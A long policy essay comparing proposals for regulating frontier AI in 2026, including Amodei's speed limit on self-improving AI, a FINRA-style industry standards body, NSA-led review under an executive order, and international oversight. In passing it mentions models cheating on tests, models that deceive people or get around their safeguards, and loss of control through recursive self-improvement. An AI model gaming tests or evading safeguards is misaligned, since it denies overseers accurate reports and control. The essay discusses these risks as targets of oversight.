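*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, 2026, by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". The proposal includes some of the most far-reaching powers now under discussion, and Anthropic would be subject to them.

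A company would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when it starts training the model or using it internally, which is earlier than most existing rules require. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that an unreleased model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. The fourth gap on the British committee's list also concerns unreleased models. The EU's powers apply chiefly to models that a developer places on the European market, so they give the AI Office little power over an experiment in a San Francisco data centre.

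Government agencies, or testers with a government licence, would then examine the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If a model failed, the government could block its release or stop an internal training run. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative procedure so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Outside evaluators with access close to that of employees would check that the company's safety practices work as described.

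In September, Amodei considered two ways to pace AI development. One was to cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. The other, which he now prefers, is for a qualified agency to block a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. A company could then go faster by making its models safer, which a cap would not reward. Parekh describes the combination of thresholds and blocking powers as close to a licence to train, and notes that the government could use it even when no danger is imminent.

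It is also more than Anthropic asked for in the spring. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed letting the government "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warned against overly broad regulatory power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) likened that plan to the American system for certifying aircraft and compared it with an OpenAI proposal from eight days earlier in which the evaluator can't block anything. Anthropic's plan had a high threshold for action, applying only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

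The speed limit is the newest idea in the outline. Amodei recommends that after a company trains a significantly more capable model, it should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better successor until people can no longer follow what is happening. A company could still sell the model during the wait if the government had not blocked it, though people can easily mistake the limit for a delay in releasing products. Under this rule alone, OpenAI could have launched GPT-6.2 Astra on the same day, but it could not have used the model to work on a successor until around the end of 2026 or the first weeks of 2027.

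Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure on the company from competitors and investors. It is better evidence of the need for a law than of hypocrisy. Amodei writes in the essay that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). A company that waited 90 days by itself could lose most of its lead, while a rule that bound all of them would put each at much less of a disadvantage.

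*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and some critics suspect regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms that helped write them. Two details count somewhat against this. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. An established company that wanted only to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

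### A hazard scale for models

A power to block dangerous models is of little use until someone defines what counts as dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, calls for a common hazard scale. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define levels of hazard and the safeguards each requires. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would check it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

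The proposal borrows from two existing systems. American laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. A harmless strain of *E. coli* needs little more than a bench and a sink, while Ebola requires sealed rooms and suits with their own air supply. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into categories by how far an accident's effects could spread. Staff at either kind of site can look up which precautions they need, and an inspector can check whether those precautions are in place.

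The comparison fails on measurement, because an inspector can weigh plutonium or identify a virus, but nobody can determine a model's hazard level from its size. Agencies would have to assign the level from test results, which change with how much computing testers use and which tools they attach to the model. A model could therefore move up a level months after release because somebody found a better way to use it. The scale would still improve on the present arrangement, in which each company defines its own levels and a rival can use OpenAI's term "Critical" to mean something else.

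The framework would place teams of federal examiners inside the companies to check the safeguards, as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors do. They would have full access to facilities and models but no say over business decisions or the content that models produce. The section on penalties covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where a company that knowingly hid a serious risk could face civil liability. The argument for a regulator began with the power to stop the release of a dangerous model, but the document does not specify whether examiners could do this for consumer models.

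ARI's *Governing Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes building on the companies' own safety frameworks instead. The federal government would set binding standards for their contents, revise those standards regularly with advice from industry and independent experts, and send examiners to check whether companies follow them. This would be quicker to set up than a new scale, since the frameworks already exist. It would also leave more of the initial thinking to the developers.

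### Slowness

The main objection to a regulator with legal powers is that political institutions move too slowly. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The history of the AI Act supports the comparison. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through, and the Commission could not enforce those rules until more than five years after its proposal.

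The United States may take as long. By September 2026 Senate negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In July a Democrat and a Republican in the House had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm (Ted Lieu's office, 2026, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and many of the new members want strict rules. But any bill would still have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, from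 the libertarian Cato Institute, which shares that preference).

Supporters reply that the slow process of legislating only has to happen once. A legislature can pass a short law that creates the powers and leave the technical details to standards that officials revise every year. Europe did this with its code of practice, which outside experts drafted in under ten months with comments from hundreds of companies and organisations. The regulator can then act quickly without waiting for the legislature. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China's aviation authority grounded the aircraft the next day, and the American one did so two days after that.

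The 737 MAX case also gives supporters of a regulator reason for concern, because it shows that a regulator with full legal powers can still depend on the company for knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and grounded it only after 346 people had died. Much of what a frontier AI regulator would need does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that OpenAI's proposal still required definitions of thresholds and organisations able to do the assessments, and that policymakers would have to do most of the work of creating them. A law more demanding than that proposal would require at least as much preparation.

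A waiting period addresses the government's slowness by slowing the companies to nearer its pace. The British institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the launch. If OpenAI had been barred for 60 days from using the model to build its successor, the testers would have had fifteen times as long before the model could be used for that work.

### Foreign developers and published weights

National law has limited reach in this field. The British committee noted that companies in the United States and China develop most advanced models, outside UK jurisdiction. A British regulator couldn't send inspectors into a laboratory in Hangzhou, and it would have trouble even in San Francisco if the American government objected.

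A regulator can control access to its market. The EU and Australia both apply their rules to developers that do business in their territory, wherever they are based, and the EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative inside the union who answers to the AI Office. Because fines depend on worldwide turnover, a company can't treat them as a small local cost. If a market is large enough, developers may also find it simpler to follow its rules everywhere. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in applying its frontier AI law to have consequences around the world.

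This works less well for a small market. A developer that dislikes Australia's standards could leave Australians without its newest model and lose little by doing so. Even from the EU, with some 450 million people, Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models (ones that handle images as well as text) in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. A government might reasonably accept such a loss to keep its rules, but its voters would have to do without the model.

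Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. Italy's data protection authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run them on their own computer. The Commission's power to recall a model has little effect once its weights are public. The British committee expects Chinese open-weight models to spread widely through the economy because they are cheap and easy to access.

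Supporters of a regulator answer that it could act before a model's weights are public, which is why the committee asks for stronger safeguards where a release can't be reversed. That would bind British developers and, with enough market pressure, some American ones. A regulator could also set conditions for the cloud companies that host large models, since few users own the hardware to run the biggest ones, and for the banks and hospitals that build on these models. These measures would reduce ordinary commercial risks a good deal but would do little about a capable attacker with rented servers in another country. The committee is already collecting evidence for a global convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.

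## The case for an industry-funded standards body under public supervision

The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing's employees because they knew the aircraft better than its own staff did. American finance uses industry knowledge more formally, through self-regulatory organisations. These are industry-funded bodies that write and enforce rules for their members under a public regulator's supervision. AI executives who favour this approach usually point to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. They hope that a similar body for AI could move faster and pay staff better than a federal agency, while having a federal agency's authority behind it.

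### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation. Its authority comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which "essentially farms out oversight" to it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Roughly 3,000 member firms fund it through fees based on their income, staff and trading. Its board must have more governors from outside the industry than from within it. The firms elect seven of the industry governors, with seats reserved for small, medium-sized and large firms.

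FINRA's staff draft a rule, the board approves it and FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC invites public comment and must approve most significant rules before they take effect. It can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and its lawyers bring cases before hearing panels, which can fine a firm, bar a broker from the industry or expel a member. The losing side can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

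Expulsion from FINRA is a serious penalty only because federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to be a member. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably can't hold that much power without government supervision. An AI standards body that could keep a model off the American market might face the same objection, so it would need a government agency that could review its decisions quickly.

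### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a US standards body modelled on FINRA and funded mostly by the industry. The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and any model that crossed them would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. Models below the thresholds, such as those of most startups and universities, would be exempt.

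At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that they deceive people or try to get around their safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was involved. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough.

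The 30 days would be a large improvement on the four days the British institute had with GPT-6.2 Astra, although "up to" would let a developer offer fewer during the voluntary phase. The later, compulsory phase would go further than the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require permission to release a model. So Hassabis and Amodei are closer than the label "self-regulation" suggests. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes them as differing mainly over who would hold the authority, since Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board should be independent, with seats for Turing Award winners (computing's highest honour), industry, government and open-source developers.

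Supporters' strongest practical argument is about money. Hassabis writes that the body would need substantial industry funding to attract world-class staff and buy computing power for large-scale tests. A private body can set salaries outside civil service pay scales, as FINRA does. It could also grow with the industry without asking Congress for a budget each year.

Hassabis also expects the body to work quickly, revising its tests perhaps every quarter and retiring old ones when they become too easy for models. FINRA is a poor precedent for this because the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested FINRA rule, and Hassabis's body would revise its tests twice in that time. The AI body could avoid the delay by keeping the tests out of its rules and asking its supervisor to approve only the general requirements. But the supervisor would then have little say over the choice of tests,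 which largely determines which models pass.

The argument that industry has the technical knowledge has a similar problem. Developers know their models best, and Hassabis wants the body to consult them on its first tests. But a developer that knows a test in advance can train a model to do well on it without making the model safer, so he wants the body eventually to write its own tests and keep them secret. To do that, it would need independent expertise fairly soon, as a government regulator would.

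### From a Treasury plan to a private authority

The proposal came when companies wanted a predictable procedure instead of sudden orders, after the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's best models in June. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised Hassabis's plan. Within days, reporters learned that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar one. Claims Journal reported that it would create an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC and give both Wall Street firms and AI companies a larger role in setting safety standards. The White House chief of staff was reviewing this second plan, but Trump had not yet done so.

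The plan left open who would pay for the regulator, which tests it would use and what the SEC would do. The SEC is an odd choice of supervisor. It regulates brokers itself, so it can judge whether FINRA treated one fairly, but it has no comparable experience with biological weapons or escaped AI agents. CAISI tests models but has never supervised a regulator.

A draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation then circulated inside the administration but had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

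OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was already working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Later that month, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had explained how it would enforce its standards.

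The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. 李 reports that some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the growing amount of testing, and that they wanted to add to its work. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the group had not approached everyone on its list. It did not expect Meta or many open-weight developers to be in the first round of assessments.

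Competitors had already objected to the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. His worry is reasonable, because if three companies set the threshold for a frontier model, they could choose one that imposes testing costs on a rival. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would protect most small developers, but not one whose models were catching up with those of the leading labs.

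On September 29 Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed a separate voluntary accord. Each company committed to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the results. The companies already did some of this or had promised to, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Officials have since met the signatories and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

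Nothing like FINRA therefore exists for AI yet. The three companies appear not to have launched their authority by early December 2026, and their plan includes no public supervisor. The government is paying attention to the accord, but the accord creates no standards body, although its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. FINRA's authority depends on a law that makes membership compulsory, and no such law exists for either arrangement.

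### Paying for one's own examiner

Nine days after Hassabis published his plan, three specialists, including former AI chiefs at the National Security Agency and NIST, examined the FINRA model in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. They think the model could work, but list five issues its designers have to resolve: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

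They compare the independence of a body funded by AI companies to that of credit-rating agencies. A bank that sells bonds pays an agency such as Moody's to grade how likely investors are to be repaid. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling a package of mortgages could sound out several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade, so agencies that were too strict lost business. A US Senate investigation later found that more than 90% of the top-rated subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 had been downgraded to junk. Bad assumptions about house prices contributed, but the agencies also had a financial reason not to question them.

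The comparison is weaker for a body modeled closely on FINRA. A broker can't switch to a more lenient body, because FINRA has no competitor, and it can't withhold its fees without losing the right to trade. A single AI body with compulsory membership and fees set by a formula would remove the main incentive that corrupted the ratings. Licensing several bodies and letting developers choose among them would restore that incentive.

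It fits the arrangements of 2026 much better. A company that dislikes the planned authority's findings could presumably leave and withdraw its funding, since no law would make it stay. The accord's auditors could be in a similar position to the rating agencies if each company picks and pays its own auditor. Certification by the authority would help only if the authority were willing to decertify an auditor for being too lenient with one of the authority's own funders.

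An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA. Thousands of firms fund FINRA, so it can antagonize almost any one of them without endangering its budget. A frontier AI body might have about six members, each supplying about 17% of the budget if they paid equal shares. Even with compulsory fees, the body would find it hard to ignore a threat by two of them to lobby Congress against it. A majority of independent board members would help, though the Council on Foreign Relations paper warns of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest gradually move a board away from public priorities.

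The proposed remedy is to separate three functions from the start, in both structure and funding. Only neutral money from outside the industry would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies, perhaps through an engineering consortium such as MLCommons, would pay for testing infrastructure that every evaluator could use. Evaluation, the testing of models, would be separate from both.

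This would stop a developer from buying an easier definition of safety. But an evaluator can apply a strict specification leniently, as an auditor can with strict accounting rules, so how evaluation is paid for matters at least as much. Evaluation is also likely to be expensive, given the salaries and computing involved. A mandatory levy on companies, with a public agency assigning the evaluator, would probably protect independence better than separation alone.

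The ban on industry money for specifications may be stricter than necessary. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for American companies, relied partly on voluntary contributions until Congress gave it a compulsory fee on listed companies in 2002. Those companies still fund the board, but they can't threaten to stop paying. Separating specification writers from testers also has a drawback, because people who write tests learn a lot from running them. The British institute caught models cheating this way, and specification writers in another organisation would need such findings quickly to keep up with quarterly revisions.

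### Access, measurement, legitimacy and secrecy

Independence is of little use if the body can't examine the models. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper. Hassabis's plan would keep that discretion until the tests had been shown to work. But the body needs good access to show that its tests work, and companies wouldn't have to provide it until the body had done so. A fixed date for compulsory participation would solve this problem, but it could make a poor test binding.

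Higher pay would help attract talent, but most of the experts already work for the companies being examined, and hiring them creates conflicts of interest that the money would not remove.

No amount of funding will solve the measurement problem soon. Models outgrow benchmarks, published results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate describes a system on one day, although its developer may change it the next. FINRA can check a broker's accounts against rules that change little from year to year, whereas a hard AI test can become too easy sooner than its builders expect, as Zero Energy did. The quarterly test updates Hassabis proposes are a sensible response, but a pass would still mean only that a model had passed that quarter's tests. His plan also has developers work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release, which may matter more than the initial pass.

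Legitimacy is harder for an industry-funded body than for an ordinary regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations authors doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would accept it as the judge of international standards. They also expect the public to distrust a body that measures the risks companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects more broadly that a handful of executives and officials are deciding how AI is governed without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. The poll suggests that a purely private authority would struggle to satisfy those respondents, but it doesn't show that they would reject a FINRA for AI, since a compulsory one would need federal law.

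FINRA's example offers no guidance on national security, because its examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A frontier AI evaluator would soon hold such information. If it had early access to every leading developer's models, foreign spies could target all of them in one place. The Council on Foreign Relations paper warns that the body could become an intelligence agency in practice, without a real one's protections. It also warns that the body could avoid dangerous subjects, leaving the United States to learn what a model can do from an adversary. Hassabis would have federal agencies and the national laboratories share this part of the testing. The authority that the three companies are planning would have to get the same help without a government supervisor, or leave the weapons questions to people with security clearances.

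## The case for review led by security agencies

An industry body would have to borrow people with security clearances to answer the most serious questions about a model. Supporters of security-led review conclude that the agencies employing those people should run the review. Those agencies would also have to respond if a model helped a foreign intelligence service break into a power grid, so they want to know beforehand what the model can do.

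The strongest argument for review led by security agencies is that they are better placed to judge what test results mean. Suppose testers find that a model can discover 40 flaws in the software that runs water plants. The model gives an adversary little if it already knows all of them, but a great deal if it needs only one more to complete an attack it has been preparing. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, has a chance of knowing which is true, while an outside tester has almost none. Somebody who has read the files on old biological weapons programmes might also recognise that an apparently unremarkable answer contains the step at which those programmes failed.

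Publication can also help attackers. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network can serve as instructions, and a ranking of models by hacking skill shows a thief which one to steal. Hassabis wants his standards body to keep its tests secret because secrecy keeps them useful for longer. But secrecy also makes warnings to defenders less convincing. When Britain's cyber defence agency told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy test, it could point to a published result. A warning based on classified evidence would probably have persuaded fewer of them.

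Security agencies can also act on what they find. Anthropic's Claude Mythos can discover thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Anthropic delayed the model's release and gave 150 participants in cyber defence a preview so they could fix flaws before attackers learned of them. A government with early access could extend this protection to small hospitals and utilities that an AI company might never contact. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems.

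The NSA has a conflict of interest, however. It breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and it sometimes keeps a software flaw secret so it can use it for break-ins, instead of telling the maker. It reportedly used one Windows flaw for more than five years, until somebody stole and published the tool it had built to exploit the flaw. In May 2017 attackers built that tool into the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals across England. An agency that saw the discoveries of every leading model would have to choose between disclosing flaws and keeping them secret much more often.

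People with clearances can contribute to a review without leading it. CAISI's agreements with five developers already allow testing in classified settings. Secret knowledge is a good reason to include the NSA in a review, but letting it decide the outcome requires a further argument.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States gave the NSA that decision in an order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. He had been due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but withdrew it hours before the ceremony, telling reporters that he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The earlier draft reportedly asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release, and the signed version reduced the limit to 30 days. David Sacks, the White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the change a "game changer" because companies could now take part without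 delaying their releases.

The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury; Homeland Security, acting through CISA; and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA.

They first had to create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark measures only those capabilities, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The order therefore leaves out much of what makes the case for security-led review persuasive.

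The director of the NSA then decides which models are covered, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other officials from the Department of War. NIST has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order doesn't require the NSA to consult it about particular models. That is an odd omission, since NIST's centre, CAISI, had already tested unreleased models.

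Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn why its model qualified. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, pointed out that a company can't refuse the label even if it declines to join the programme. Breaking Defense describes the NSA's assessment as the only part of the system that companies can't opt out of.

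The next step is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered and, if it is, give officials access for up to 30 days. The order requires protections for the company's secrets during this time, including against leaks by insiders. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners" before everyone else, so the public could wait longer than 30 days after the government first sees it, depending on how long the partners have exclusive access.

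The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need advanced models for defence. This may be the most useful step in the process because it gives defenders time to patch their systems. It also gives officials a say in which firms get a valuable product before their competitors, and the order contains no detailed criteria for choosing the partners.

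Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Washington law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that the order does not specify what happens to a company that stays out. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, another law firm, write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that such a company may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner for other models. They still consider the American approach light compared with the EU's, which is a fair reading of the order's text.

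The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, and several senators wrote to the administration to ask for details. It is unclear whether the government has released it since. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what a developer has to hand over, how officials pick trusted partners or whether a company can contest the NSA's decision.

### The Super Intelligence Force

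On October 4, 2026, Trump put a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of the wider policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the three other leaders as Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists Sacks, the vice president, the defence secretary and the Treasury secretary as members.

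An intelligence chief leads the task force, but it is not purely a security body. Ferguson's agency enforces consumer protection law, and Kupor's job is to staff the civil service. All four leaders trained as lawyers, so they will need others to judge a model's abilities. Clayton supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020, which could matter if the administration returns to the idea of a self-regulatory organisation. Agreement may be hard to reach, because the task force has to reconcile what Curi (2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

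The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. It then had 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government should be responsible for. It also commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". The study could therefore fill the gap that the cyber-only benchmark leaves.

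Members divided up the work at that meeting. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of carrying out the September accord with AI companies. Michael took on a system for incident reports, which the task force had already demanded without specifying penalties. Members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

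The most concrete result so far is a set of dates that the six companies that signed the accord agreed to after a meeting with the task force. By December 31, 2026, they are to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

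Setting dates is an improvement on an accord that had none. But hiring an auditor and convening a board committee are ordinary corporate governance, and a civilian agency could have negotiated both. The task force has not yet published anything that depended on an intelligence chief's access to secrets.

### Licensing without a statute

The main criticism of the American arrangement is that it isn't voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It defines licensing as government control over the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and argues that the administration took over all three during the summer without explicit authority from Congress.

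The sequence of events is central to the argument. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had asked for a limited preview and knew who was taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

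The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that a company that has just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market will interpret a request as an order. It adds that the administration had other disputes with Anthropic. The Pentagon had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and the two sides were in court over it.

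The think tank worries most about favouritism. Without public rules, officials could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank presents both cases as hypothetical.

It accepts government power over releases in principle and allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. This position is close to the case for a regulator with legal powers. The two sides disagree more about who should set the conditions for stopping a model than about whether a president should ever be able to stop one.

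The administration rejects the description. The order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation" and makes cooperation with industry the national policy. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president repeated the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them when the White House presented the September accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also reads the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. A defender could add that the export controls came from a separate body of law, which the Commerce Department could have used without the June order.

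### What outsiders can check

The administration is right that the order is voluntary in the narrow legal sense, since it creates no licensing requirement and a developer that refuses access does not break it. But federal policy as a whole was not voluntary, because the export controls were compulsory.

OpenAI's own statement also shows that the government changed the release of a leading model within a month of the order. The reported approval came twelve days after the limited preview. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have been free to launch without that approval, because the public evidence for it is a news report, not a published decision.

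OpenAI's motives are even less certain. Fear of export controls is a plausible explanation given the timing, and Altman clearly would have preferred an open launch. But OpenAI also sells to the government, and it may have shared some of the concern about hacking. A much better test would be a developer that refused such a request and released its model anyway, but the Center for American Progress describes no such case.

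The public record isn't enough to determine whether the controls on Anthropic were a sound precaution or a punishment. Judging that would require the evidence officials had about Mythos and Fable, and a comparison with how officials treated equally capable models. Much of that evidence is probably secret, and the comparison would depend partly on a classified benchmark. If the NSA set its threshold badly or applied it unevenly, few people outside the government could show it.

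Some of this secrecy is avoidable. Test questions and details of unfixed flaws need protection, but officials could publish the time limits for a review, the criteria for trusted partners and a route of appeal without helping an attacker. Judges could hear the appeals in private. Congress created a special court in 1978 to rule on secret surveillance requests, and critics complain that it approves nearly all of them after hearing only from the government. A court for AI disputes could avoid that weakness, because the developer would know about the case and could send lawyers with security clearances to argue its side.

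## The case for an international body

A court of that kind would hear from the American government and, usually, an American developer, but not from Norway or Kenya, where people use the same models and would suffer from the same mistakes. Supporters of an international body start from the concern that people affected by these decisions have no part in making them.

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading models, and the two countries hold about 75% and 15%, respectively, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. Most other governments can't summon a developer's executives, inspect its data centres or build a rival model, and they may learn of a breach months late,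 as Australia did.

A government that hosts AI developers has little reason to give foreigners' losses as much weight as its own citizens' losses. If an American president delays a model, American companies lose revenue and complain, but no American voter is worse off if he allows its release and it helps somebody attack a hospital in Nairobi.

Governments that regulate alone also worry that their AI companies will move to a more lenient country or fall behind foreign rivals. Moving would be hard for a frontier developer, which depends on scarce staff, chips and electricity, but the worry still affects policy, as it did when Trump withdrew the first version of his June order. If every country with a large developer adopted the same rule at the same time, none would have that reason not to regulate.

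An international body could also save money. Few governments could build a test like Zero Energy, and it would be wasteful for dozens of them to build one separately for the same model.

An international body could assess the science, test models or broker political agreements. Small institutions already exist for each of these jobs, and some are much further along than others.

### Shared scientific assessment

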